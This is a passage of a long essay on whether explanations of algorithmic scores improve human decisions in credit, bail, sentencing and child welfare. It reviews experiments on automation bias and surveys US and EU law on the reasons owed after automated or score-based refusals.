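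Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restricting what the model may write, making it fill in a fixed structure, and verifying the result. With enough of these restrictions, the letter starts to look like a more politely worded list of reason codes, which may be all Ruth needs from it. The language model could add something by answering her questions, such as how her score would change if she paid off half the debt, provided it ran the scorecard rather than guessing.

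If the language model itself made the recommendation, the bank has no such table. It can check the letter against Ruth's file and find that she did miss three payments and does owe money, but it can't confirm that either fact contributed to the refusal.

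## Do people decide better when a score comes with an explanation?

Suppose Ruth's bank starts printing faithful reasons beside each score, so that Paul, the loan officer, can see that missed payments lowered her score by nine points. He might decide better, or he might only feel surer of a decision he would have made anyway. We have little direct evidence about people in his position, because most studies of officials at work concern scores that came without reasons, and most experiments on explanations use volunteers and artificial tasks. The studies of officials do show how people decide with scores alone, which is the baseline that explanations would have to improve on.

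### Virginia's judges and young defendants

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies. The state hoped to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison, so its sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative for those who scored below a certain number. Judges could ignore the recommendation.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants who scored just below that cut-off with those who scored just above it. The two groups differed little except in what the guidelines recommended. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. So the judges paid attention to the score, but they diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the guidelines recommended diversion.

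Stevenson and Doleac also compared sentencing before and after judges began receiving the scores, using defendants the policy didn't cover as a benchmark. Judges locked up about as many nonviolent offenders as before, but more of those with high scores and fewer of those with low ones. If the scores had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend, crime should have fallen, but they found no robust evidence that it did. In the version published five years later, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

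Part of the reason was the defendants' age. Young people reoffend more, so the formula gave them high scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. After the scores were introduced, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. If judges had always followed the recommendations, it would have risen by 15 points.

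Whether this leniency was a mistake depends on whether a sentence should only prevent crime or must also be deserved. An explanation might have helped the judges apply the leniency more precisely. A judge who learned that a 20-year-old's score was high mainly because of his age could have discounted his age and still taken his criminal record seriously. Stevenson and Doleac didn't test this, and judges who see more of the formula may find more excuses to depart from the score for people they like. In the courts that responded most to the scores, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

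Future crime is also hard to predict, and no explanation could have fixed that. Even under ideal conditions, the predictions accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. They still sorted many defendants into riskier and safer groups, but a judge who understood such a score perfectly would know little about what a particular defendant would do.

### A trial in Dane County

A randomised trial gives stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, and researchers ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest there, a judge decides whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history, scores the person's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns those scores into a recommendation.

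In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff gave the judge a printout if the case number ended in an even digit. It contained the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history, on which they were based. These judges therefore got slightly more than a bare score. They could see which facts went into it, but not how much each one counted.

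To find out whether the printout improved decisions, researchers have to know which decisions were wrong. That is difficult because a judge who demands cash never learns how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) get round this by comparing outcomes between randomly assigned groups. In an invented example, 1,000 defendants are randomly assigned to a group whose judge sees the printout and 1,000 to a group whose judge doesn't. The judge releases 700 people on a signature bond in each group, and 560 of them behave well without the printout, compared with 575 with it.

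Nobody knows how many of the other 300 people in each group would have behaved well. But people were assigned to the groups at random, so each full group should contain about the same number who would. If the judge with the printout released 15 more of these people, that judge must have demanded cash unnecessarily from 15 fewer. The number of released people who misbehaved also fell by 15, from 140 to 125. The printout therefore prevented 30 errors, even though we don't know the total number of errors in either group.

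Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from a real-world trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation about 70 percent of the time without the printout and about 75.5 percent with it, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly.

A likely reason is that the recommendations were worse than the judge's own decisions. When the two disagreed, the recommendations were usually harsher, and Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that a court that always followed them would have demanded cash unnecessarily more often, especially from non-white defendants. A large language model from 2024 or earlier also did worse than the judge. A judge who agrees more often with poor advice makes better decisions only if the advice is right in those additional cases.

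Whether the judge decides better than the formula depends on how bad each kind of error is. For new violent crime, the judge does better even if demanding cash unnecessarily is only about a third as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judge only if demanding cash unnecessarily is at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed date.

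These results come from interim data in one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the same trial to simulate how the estimated effect would change if judges with different biases had taken part. The way a court works may also matter. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a sister trial in four Utah counties, where the judge holds no hearing and decides from the charges, a police affidavit, an online search for past crimes and, in some cases, the scores. This is closer to Paul's situation than a courtroom hearing is, because a judge who never meets the defendant has fewer ways to notice what the formula missed.

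### When the score was wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would end up in care or be reported again. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

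A software fault then corrupted some of the scores, often by entering zero where the records contained something else. This created a natural test of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system. People may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or act because it flagged one by mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived and compared the scores workers saw with those they should have seen.

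The workers took the scores into account. Among cases whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. But they often noticed when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low received services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range.

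They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases labelled mandatory and still investigated 57 percent of those that had the label only because of the fault. Perhaps they thought an unnecessary visit was better than a missed case of abuse. De-Arteaga and colleagues count a score as wrong only if it differs from what the model should have calculated, but a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child.

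The workers were given no explanation of any score, but they had the phone call and the county's records, and they had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether an explanation would have helped. A worker who saw "previous reports: 0" beside the score might have remembered the family and discovered the fault. Or she might have trusted the summary, never opened the records, and missed more children as a result.

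### More agreement, same accuracy

Experiments that add an explanation have mostly had disappointing results. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a large 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which statistically pooled the results of earlier experiments. About half of those experiments gave people an explanation along with an AI system's advice, and the explanation did not significantly improve their decisions. An average like this can include some explanations that helped and others that did harm, so we need to look at individual experiments.

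In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that people accepted a system's advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate. The systems they used are long out of date, but people may still react to explanations in the same way. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) summarises that result and an earlier experiment in which people guessed others' incomes. In that experiment, explanations that went beyond stating the system's confidence did not significantly affect trust and could make decisions less accurate.

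Explanations can raise accuracy just by making people agree with the score more often, which is easy to mistake for better judgment. Suppose Paul reviews 100 files at a bank, and the score points to the right decision in 80 of them. He follows the score 70 percent of the time, regardless of whether it is right, and otherwise does the opposite. He is then right about 62 files, 56 where he followed a good score and 6 where he rejected a bad one. The bank then adds explanations that make him more trusting, and he follows the score 85 percent of the time, still regardless of whether it is right. He is now right about 71 files, but he rejects only 3 of the 20 bad scores instead of 6.

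His accuracy has improved, but he also follows the score more often when it is wrong, which is called overreliance. Telling him to follow the score more often would have had the same effect without any explanations. If the explanations had helped him tell good scores from bad, he might have followed 75 of the 80 good ones and only 8 of the 20 bad ones, and been right 87 times. An experiment therefore has to report what people do when the advice is wrong, as well as how often they are right.

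*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that users can correct. The model first identifies features that people have names for, such as scaly skin, and then bases its diagnosis on them. Users can see which features it found, correct any that look wrong and see how the diagnosis changes. Twelve people with experience of skin disease, from trainees to consultants, each used it to diagnose ten photographs. Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a similar model.

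These explanations brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not make them significantly more accurate, and people sometimes trusted the model when they shouldn't have. All of the medical participants got explanations, so the comparison with no explanation comes only from the blackjack players. Only 7 of the 12 medical participants, and 23 of the 52 blackjack players who could, ever changed a feature to test the model.

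### A parole experiment

Daish and colleagues tried to make decisions fairer rather than more accurate. They asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole, using candidate profiles adapted from the Broward County data on COMPAS, the American risk tool. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with a recommendation from what they took to be an AI system, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of the system's racial bias. The researchers had simulated the recommendations, which were right exactly half the time, and made the charts with a random number generator.

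Overall accuracy was about 60 percent in all three conditions. The charts didn't significantly reduce automation bias either. Participants agreed with the recommendation 58.9 percent of the time without a chart and 56.6 percent with one, and they found the version with charts harder to use.

Encouragingly, Daish and colleagues found that fairness improved when people had recommendations, and improved further when they also had charts. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black candidates and on white candidates was 27 points when people decided alone, 17 with recommendations and 11 with recommendations and charts. The gap between male and female candidates shrank in much the same way.

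However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone with no racial bias who judges four Black and four white candidates could easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. If that person is right 60 percent of the time, chance alone produces an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported gaps follow almost the same pattern. Daish and colleagues say they simulated this problem beforehand and found that it made no significant difference, but it would be safer to wait for an experiment with equal numbers of decisions before crediting the charts with narrowing the gap.

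The same doubt applies to their finding that participants got better at denying parole to the right people. On average, 45 percent of a participant's denials were correct when the participant decided alone, and 63 percent were correct with the charts. But half of the candidates had reoffended, so if participants were right in 60 percent of cases, more than half of their denials, combined across participants, must have been correct. The average per participant can be as low as 45 percent only if some participants rarely denied parole and were mostly wrong when they did, which is more likely in 8 decisions than in 32.

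### What an explanation is worth

Guo and colleagues offer a way to work out in advance whether an explanation could help. They treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it improves a decision, measured in whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as money or correct diagnoses. They compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant statistics and draws every correct conclusion from them.

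Consider 100 applicants who all score 61 and have all told Paul that they were ill last year. For 50 of them, missed payments lowered the score. They are well again and only 3 will default. For the other 50, heavy debts lowered the score, and 9 will default. As before, the bank earns 500 euros on a loan that a borrower repays and loses 4,500 on a default. (All these figures are invented.)

An ideal decision-maker who couldn't tell the applicants apart would refuse them all, since lending to everyone would lose 10,000 euros. With the files, the ideal decision-maker would lend to the first 50 and earn 10,000. Now suppose that Paul, reading the files unaided, recognises 30 of those 50 and lends only to them, earning about 6,000. With explanations he recognises 35 and earns about 7,000. Guo and colleagues would distinguish three values:

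$$\text{theoretic value} = R_X - R_\varnothing = 10{,}000 - 0 = 10{,}000$$

$$\text{human-complementary value} = R_X - R_A = 10{,}000 - 6{,}000 = 4{,}000$$

$$\text{behavioural value} = B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}} = 7{,}000 - 6{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

Here *R* is what the ideal decision-maker earns with the files (*X*), with no information about individuals (∅), or with only Paul's unaided decisions (*A*). *B* is what Paul earns with or without the explanation. The theoretic value is the most anyone could gain from the information in the files. The human-complementary value is the part Paul hasn't already used. Only the behavioural value measures how much the explanation changed what he earns, and finding it requires an experiment.

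Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation can't improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who already has the file and the score. Software computes the explanation from the file and the score, so it adds no information. An explanation can therefore help only if the reader lacks part of the file or doesn't make full use of it. Both are often true. A list of reasons gives Paul new information if the bank shows him only a total of 61. If he has the whole file but only four minutes to read it, the list may direct him to the right page.

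They then reanalysed two older experiments, in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews or decide whether a product review was positive.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Words that mattered to the model | +10 points |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 points |
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 points |
| Positive or negative book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 point |
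| Positive or negative beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 points |

Explanations had a lot to add when people were trying to spot fake reviews, because people do this poorly. They added little when people were judging whether a customer liked a beer, since readers can easily tell that themselves. Guo and colleagues point out that a small trial without explanations would have revealed this before anyone designed an explanation.

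Random highlighting helped people spot fake reviews nearly as much as real highlighting did, even though it couldn't show them which words suggested a review was fake. It may have made people read more carefully or made the system seem more authoritative. Either way, much of an explanation's benefit may not depend on its content, so an experiment that compares a real explanation only with no explanation can easily overstate how much the content helps.

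### Reasons that are cheap to check

In a 2024 article discussed by Guo and colleagues, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the advice. If a program solves a maze and draws the route, for example, anyone can trace the line to see whether it reaches the exit. That takes much less work than solving the maze, so people can catch a wrong answer without being good at mazes.

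A credit score is only partly like this. If the explanation lists three missed payments, Paul can look them up and might find that one was recorded by mistake. He can't check whether people with files like Ruth's default as often as the score implies, and nobody can yet check whether she will. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly point out that most people can see that a photograph labelled "cat" shows a dog, but can't see which child is at risk or which defendant will miss a court date. So reasons should help Paul find wrong entries and notice facts that the score left out, such as the hospital stay, but we shouldn't expect them to make him better at predicting who will default.

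Guo and colleagues think Fok and Weld's condition is too strict. Telling Paul that the score is often wrong about people with short credit histories wouldn't let him verify any particular score, but it could still help him decide better by showing him when to rely on other things he knows. This seems right, and it suggests the most useful note beside a score may describe the score's weaknesses rather than justify the result.

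Working conditions affect whether people do the checking. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on automated advice when they were short of time or the task was complicated, and relied on it less when they had to account for their decisions to others. If the bank gives Paul a paragraph of reasons but no extra time to read the file, he may read the paragraph instead of the file. A fluent paragraph from a language model might increase this risk, although the experiments described here mostly used charts, highlighted words and examples.

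### Better decisions and better feelings

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation was clear, satisfying or trustworthy. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, describes frameworks that separate these answers from task performance. This separation is needed because the two can differ. In research on Facebook's News Feed that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, explanations helped people understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct.

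Ruth's bank could make the same mistake if it asked its officers whether they liked the new explanations. Suppose 80 percent said the reasons made them more comfortable refusing people. Morale might improve, and the officers might write better letters, but they could still be refusing exactly the same applicants as before. They could also have stopped looking for hospital stays, because a refusal that comes with reasons seems to need no further checking.

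The bank could find out more by copying the Dane County trial. Officers would see the score with its reasons on even-numbered applications and the score alone on odd-numbered ones. After two years, the bank would count the repaid and defaulted loans in each group. By the same arithmetic as in the bail cases, if officers who saw the reasons approved 20 more good borrowers per 1,000 applicants and no more bad ones, they must have wrongly refused 20 fewer. The bank should also plant errors in a few files, such as another customer's missed payment, and compare how often officers notice them with and without the reasons.

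## Where does the law already require reasons for a score?

American lenders must give reasons for a refusal, whether or not the reasons improve decisions. If Ruth's bank were American, it would break the law by writing only, "Your score is 61. We require 65." European law would also entitle her to more than that, though often only if she asked. Nearly all the American and European rules require an explanation of the score or its part in the decision, but hardly any require the decision-maker to justify using the score.

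### What an American lender must write

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion and similar characteristics, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B that deals with refusals, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must do so in writing, and it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. (Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all this orally.)

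The lender must give the main reasons for a refusal, and they must be specific. Under the regulation, it is not enough to say that the refusal was based on the lender's internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

The rules also cover decisions that combine a formula with a person's judgment. If Ruth is refused at the scoring stage, the bank's letter must list factors that the software scored. If she passes that stage and Paul refuses her after reading her file, the letter must list the facts he reviewed, even if they also counted towards her score. Some lenders have a middle band of scores that lead to neither approval nor refusal, and if Paul refuses someone in that band, the reasons must come from both the formula and his assessment. Ruth's case is closest to this third one because her bank lets Paul lend to people below the cut-off, so the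 bank couldn't attribute her refusal to the formula alone if Paul's judgment contributed to it.

This is a demand for an explanation, and a thin one. A letter that read "missed payments; amount owed" would probably comply.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties for lenders that rely on outside information. According to the CFPB, a lender must disclose that it used such information, along with any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered the score. It may have to list a fifth factor if the number of recent credit enquiries was one of them. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the lender must also identify the company that supplied the report, so that the applicant knows where to look for errors. An applicant therefore gets these disclosures if the lender learns about her late rent from a reporting company, but not if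 she handed over her rent receipts herself.

A single letter may thus contain two different lists of reasons, because the bank can't use the credit bureau's list in place of its own. Suppose the bureau lowered Ruth's score mainly for her short credit history, and the bank combined that score with its own records and refused her mainly because she had missed payments on an earlier loan. The letter would have to give the short history as a key factor in the bureau's score and the missed payments as the bank's reason.

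Landlords and employers who turn someone down because of a consumer report also have duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but they don't have to give specific reasons, as a lender does. Ruth could be refused both a loan and a flat because of her missed payments, and she would have a right to the main reasons only for the loan. Even if the applicants suing Eightfold persuade the court that its scores are consumer reports, employers won't have to say why they preferred someone else.

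### Complex models and the rules of 2026

In May 2022 the CFPB (2022) announced that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms. It published this view in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which it withdrew on 12 May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents.

Lenders still have the duty described in the withdrawn circular, because it comes from the Act and the regulation, which remain in force. In August 2026 the official commentary on Regulation B still required accurate reasons, with no exception for models that are hard to interpret. A lender that uses a neural network must therefore send the same kind of letter as Ruth's bank. It may have trouble writing one, because methods of explaining such models often disagree. When they do, the lender can't be sure its letter is accurate, and a regulator would find it hard to prove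 the letter wrong.

Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three amendments, none of which changes the duty to give reasons. But one limits how people can use those reasons. It removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a group, even if nobody intended that. Suppose one lender's letters often give length of residence as a reason for refusal, and a consumer group shows that counting it leads the lender to refuse more Black applicants. The group could have used this to start a case under the old text, but it would now need evidence of intent or another law to rely on.

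The amendment may not last, and some states are taking the opposite approach. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reported in August that a court challenge to the new rule was under way and that Illinois had enacted its own standard for credit decisions that unintentionally harm a group.

### Secret scores and due process

When a public body uses a score, Americans can also appeal to the Constitution, which forbids the state from taking liberty or property without due process of law. In two well-known cases, courts considered how much a person may learn about a secret formula.

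A Wisconsin judge referred to Eric Loomis's high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, after he pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the company that sold COMPAS kept the weights secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because he could check the answers and records that went into the scores, and because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

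But the court limited how judges may use the scores. A score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports that contain scores must carry written warnings, including that the seller won't disclose how it weighs the factors and that some studies have found the tool more likely to rate minority defendants as high risk. Judges who consider a score must also state other factors that independently support the sentence.

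So Loomis got no explanation of his score, but a defendant like him is entitled to a justification of the sentence. The judge therefore can't simply defer to the score, but a judge influenced by it can usually find respectable grounds for the sentence afterwards. If a risk assessment leads a judge to treat poverty as a reason for prison, as it apparently did in the experiment by Skeem and her colleagues, the judge can cite a poor employment record and never mention the assessment.

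In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let teachers go to trial on their claim that the district's rating system denied them due process. A private company's secret formula estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results, and the district used the resulting ratings in decisions about dismissal. A teacher could have lost her job because of an error in the data or the code, and she had no way to recalculate her own rating. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of ratings they couldn't verify.

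The same judge rejected the teachers' argument that it was irrational to use the ratings at all, but allowed them to pursue their claim that the district had to let them check their ratings. The case set no binding rule for other courts because it ended before trial.

### Colorado and California

Some American states have begun to regulate automated decisions more broadly. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 and replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one, Senate Bill 189. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

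According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, an organisation that uses an automated decision-making tool must give the person a plain-language description of the tool's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* adds that the notice must describe the decision, explain how to request more information about the tool and the data it used, and tell the person about the rights to correct wrong data and to ask for human review.

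An employer might satisfy the first part of that list by writing, "We did not select you. Our software ranked your application, and a recruiter took the ranking into account." The applicant would learn that software was involved, which the people in the Workday case often couldn't establish. To learn why it ranked her low, she would have to make a further request and get a useful answer. The 2024 law would also have required a statement of the principal reasons for the decision.

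The legislature told the attorney general to write more detailed rules, which will partly determine how much the notices contain. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the state had adopted them. The rules extend to decisions about existing loans and to debt collection, and they specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

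California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, housing and loans, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A person can then ask such a business what it used the technology for, how the technology processed her data to produce its output, and what outcome followed. These answers come closer to an explanation than a description of the tool's role would.

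The Californian rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. If Ruth lived in California and Paul had time to do that, she would have no claim under these rules. Colorado's law would still apply as long as the score materially influenced him. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that banks and credit bureaus hold, because federal law already governs it.

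### Europe's rule and the gap in it

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to both companies and public bodies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) lists three exceptions, for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and consent. When an exception applies, the organisation must still protect the person's interests. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision before a human.

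Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives anyone subject to an automated decision a right to an explanation. They can ask the responsible organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

The word "solely" left a gap, because a credit bureau could say that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The bank could say that one of its staff had decided, and that it couldn't explain the score because the bureau hadn't disclosed its method.

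In its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. In those cases the credit bureau that produced the score owes the explanation. The case concerned a woman whose loan application had failed. When she asked SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, about her score, it told her in general terms how scoring works but kept the weights secret. Making the bureau explain seems sensible, since only the bureau knows how the score came about, although the bank still knows things the bureau doesn't, such as why it chose its cut-off.

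### An account that people can follow

The court did not say what meaningful information would look like until 2025, when it decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The case began when a mobile phone company refused someone a monthly contract because of a poor credit assessment. According to Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, the court held that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. This is meant to let her express her view and contest the decision.

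The organisation doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. The court doubted that a formula or a detailed description of every step would count as an explanation, because most people couldn't follow it. An experiment by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British lenders, gives this some support. It found that people who received more information about how a credit algorithm works showed worse judgment on average.

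The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed with different data. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it too may leave out the entries Ruth would want to dispute. The requirement to tell her which data went into the decision should help, provided courts don't accept the counterfactual instead.

Companies often reply that their methods are trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Austria had generally exempted trade secrets from disclosure, but the ruling doesn't allow this because the interests must be weighed in each case. Data Protection Report points out that the ruling leaves unclear what a company must provide if even the developers can't fully understand the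 model.

The European standard is stricter than Regulation B in one respect, because a bare list of factors doesn't show how the organisation used them. In April 2025 a German regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), read Article 15 as covering how much each piece of data affected a score. The European standard is weaker in another respect, because Article 15 applies only to people who ask and only when the decision counts as automated, while an American lender has to give reasons, or offer them, to everyone it refuses.

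### Lightning, then thunder

That condition was at issue in four cases that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided on 21 October 2026. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* reports that SCHUFA replied with tables of scores, ratings and probabilities and referred them to its website for the rest. A higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose more, including the weight it gave the main criteria.

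The Federal Court set those orders aside because the Dresden judges hadn't checked whether any company had relied heavily on the scores in a decision that seriously affected the claimants. Without such a decision, neither Article 22 nor the duty to explain the score applies. The claimants have to prove that such a decision was made, and the Dresden court must now look into it.

A customer refused by a bank would find it very hard to prove how the bank decided, so the Federal Court made the proof easier. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, the claimant only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive.

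Suppose Ruth's copy of her SCHUFA data shows that her bank received a score on 3 May, and the bank's refusal is dated 5 May. She can rely on the presumption without knowing anything about Paul or the cut-off. SCHUFA could rebut it by showing, for instance, that the bank refuses everyone with her income whatever their score. Otherwise SCHUFA would owe her an explanation, and the Federal Court indicated that replies like those of 2023 wouldn't be good enough.

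SCHUFA welcomed the judgments, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), and had some reason to. Under this reading of the law, someone who wants to understand her score before applying for a flat can't demand the weights. She can get a copy of her data, but if SCHUFA made a mistake in using it, she may find out only after the landlord has chosen someone else. The cases concern SCHUFA's older scores, which it plans to phase out by the end of 2028. The presumption should matter for longer, because it rests on the data protection regulation and other companies' scores fall under the same articles.

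### Since 20 November 2026

A new European directive on consumer credit, which applies from 20 November 2026, also requires lenders to explain, on request, any assessment of an applicant that involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must be clear and comprehensible, and cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the decision. A lender that refuses her must promptly tell her if it used automated processing and inform her of these rights.

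Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the directive applies whenever the assessment "involves" it, so Ruth's bank can no longer avoid explaining itself by pointing out that Paul made the final decision. Ruth also doesn't have to prove how strongly he relied on the score. Because the explanation comes from the bank, it can cover the cut-off and any information that SCHUFA never had.

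Germany added a provision on scoring, section 37a, to its data protection act through the law that implements this directive. Reuters reports that it requires SCHUFA to explain its methods transparently, whether or not there has been a refusal. If that is right, the Federal Court's condition already matters much less for new requests in Germany. No court has settled the matter, and other commentators think the condition will survive because the provision stays close to the European regulation.

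The provision may also restrict what goes into a score. In February 2026 the industry association Bitkom (2026) complained that the government's draft banned the use of address data without exception. A ban like that does something an explanation can't, because the legislature decides that nothing justifies counting the data, however well it predicts default. (It may not help the person who asked what a flat had to do with finances, since a recent move may not count as address data.)

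### High-risk AI and a fine for Uber

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. It covers systems the Act lists as high-risk, including many used to assess borrowers, job applicants and claimants of public benefits. People can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer that used hiring software would therefore owe the explanation, rather than the company that built the software.

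The right will have little practical effect before 2 December 2027, when, according to National Law Review, the Act's requirements for these systems begin to apply. It applies only where other European law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will probably matter more for jobs and benefits than for loans. A simple points table like the one at Ruth's bank may not count as AI under the Act, which defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer how to produce its output.

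"The main elements of the decision" could mean more than the factors in a score. If an employer rejects an applicant because the software gave her 2 out of 5 and company policy excludes everyone below 3, the policy is surely one of those elements. A court might require the employer to state the policy, but the article doesn't clearly require the employer to defend it.

European authorities have meanwhile shown that they will enforce the older rules. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros, almost 2 percent of its worldwide turnover in 2025, after complaints from 171 people. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that no human had assessed these cases, which breached Article 22, and that Uber had not been transparent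 enough. Uber has appealed, so the finding and the amount could change.

Better explanations alone wouldn't have made the suspensions lawful. A driver whose ratings had fallen for months might have known exactly why he lost his account, but in the authority's view, Uber still had to have someone review his case with enough information and power to reach a different decision.

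## Can audits, appeals or human review take the place of an explanation?

Suppose Ruth's bank offers her other protections instead of written reasons. Outside experts will test the score, and Ruth may see her file, correct it, and appeal to a manager who can grant the loan. Or the bank could drop the score and publish a plain rule, such as refusing anyone who missed three payments in the past year. People want reasons for at least four purposes: to find errors, to prevent unfair treatment, to let the person challenge the decision, and to keep someone answerable for it. The bank's alternatives are a fair substitute for reasons only if they serve the same purposes.

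### Testing the score

An independent test can find general errors and unfair treatment better than a letter to Ruth can. Testers with thousands of files can check whether people with 61 points default as often as the bank claims, and whether the bank refuses women more often than men with similar finances. Ruth couldn't learn either from the reasons in her letter.

But such a test can easily miss a mistake in one file. Suppose 50 of 10,000 files contain another customer's missed payment. Those mix-ups can change the share of wrong decisions by at most half a percentage point, so the testers may well report that the score works. If they also checked 200 random files with the applicants, they should expect to find only one of the 50.

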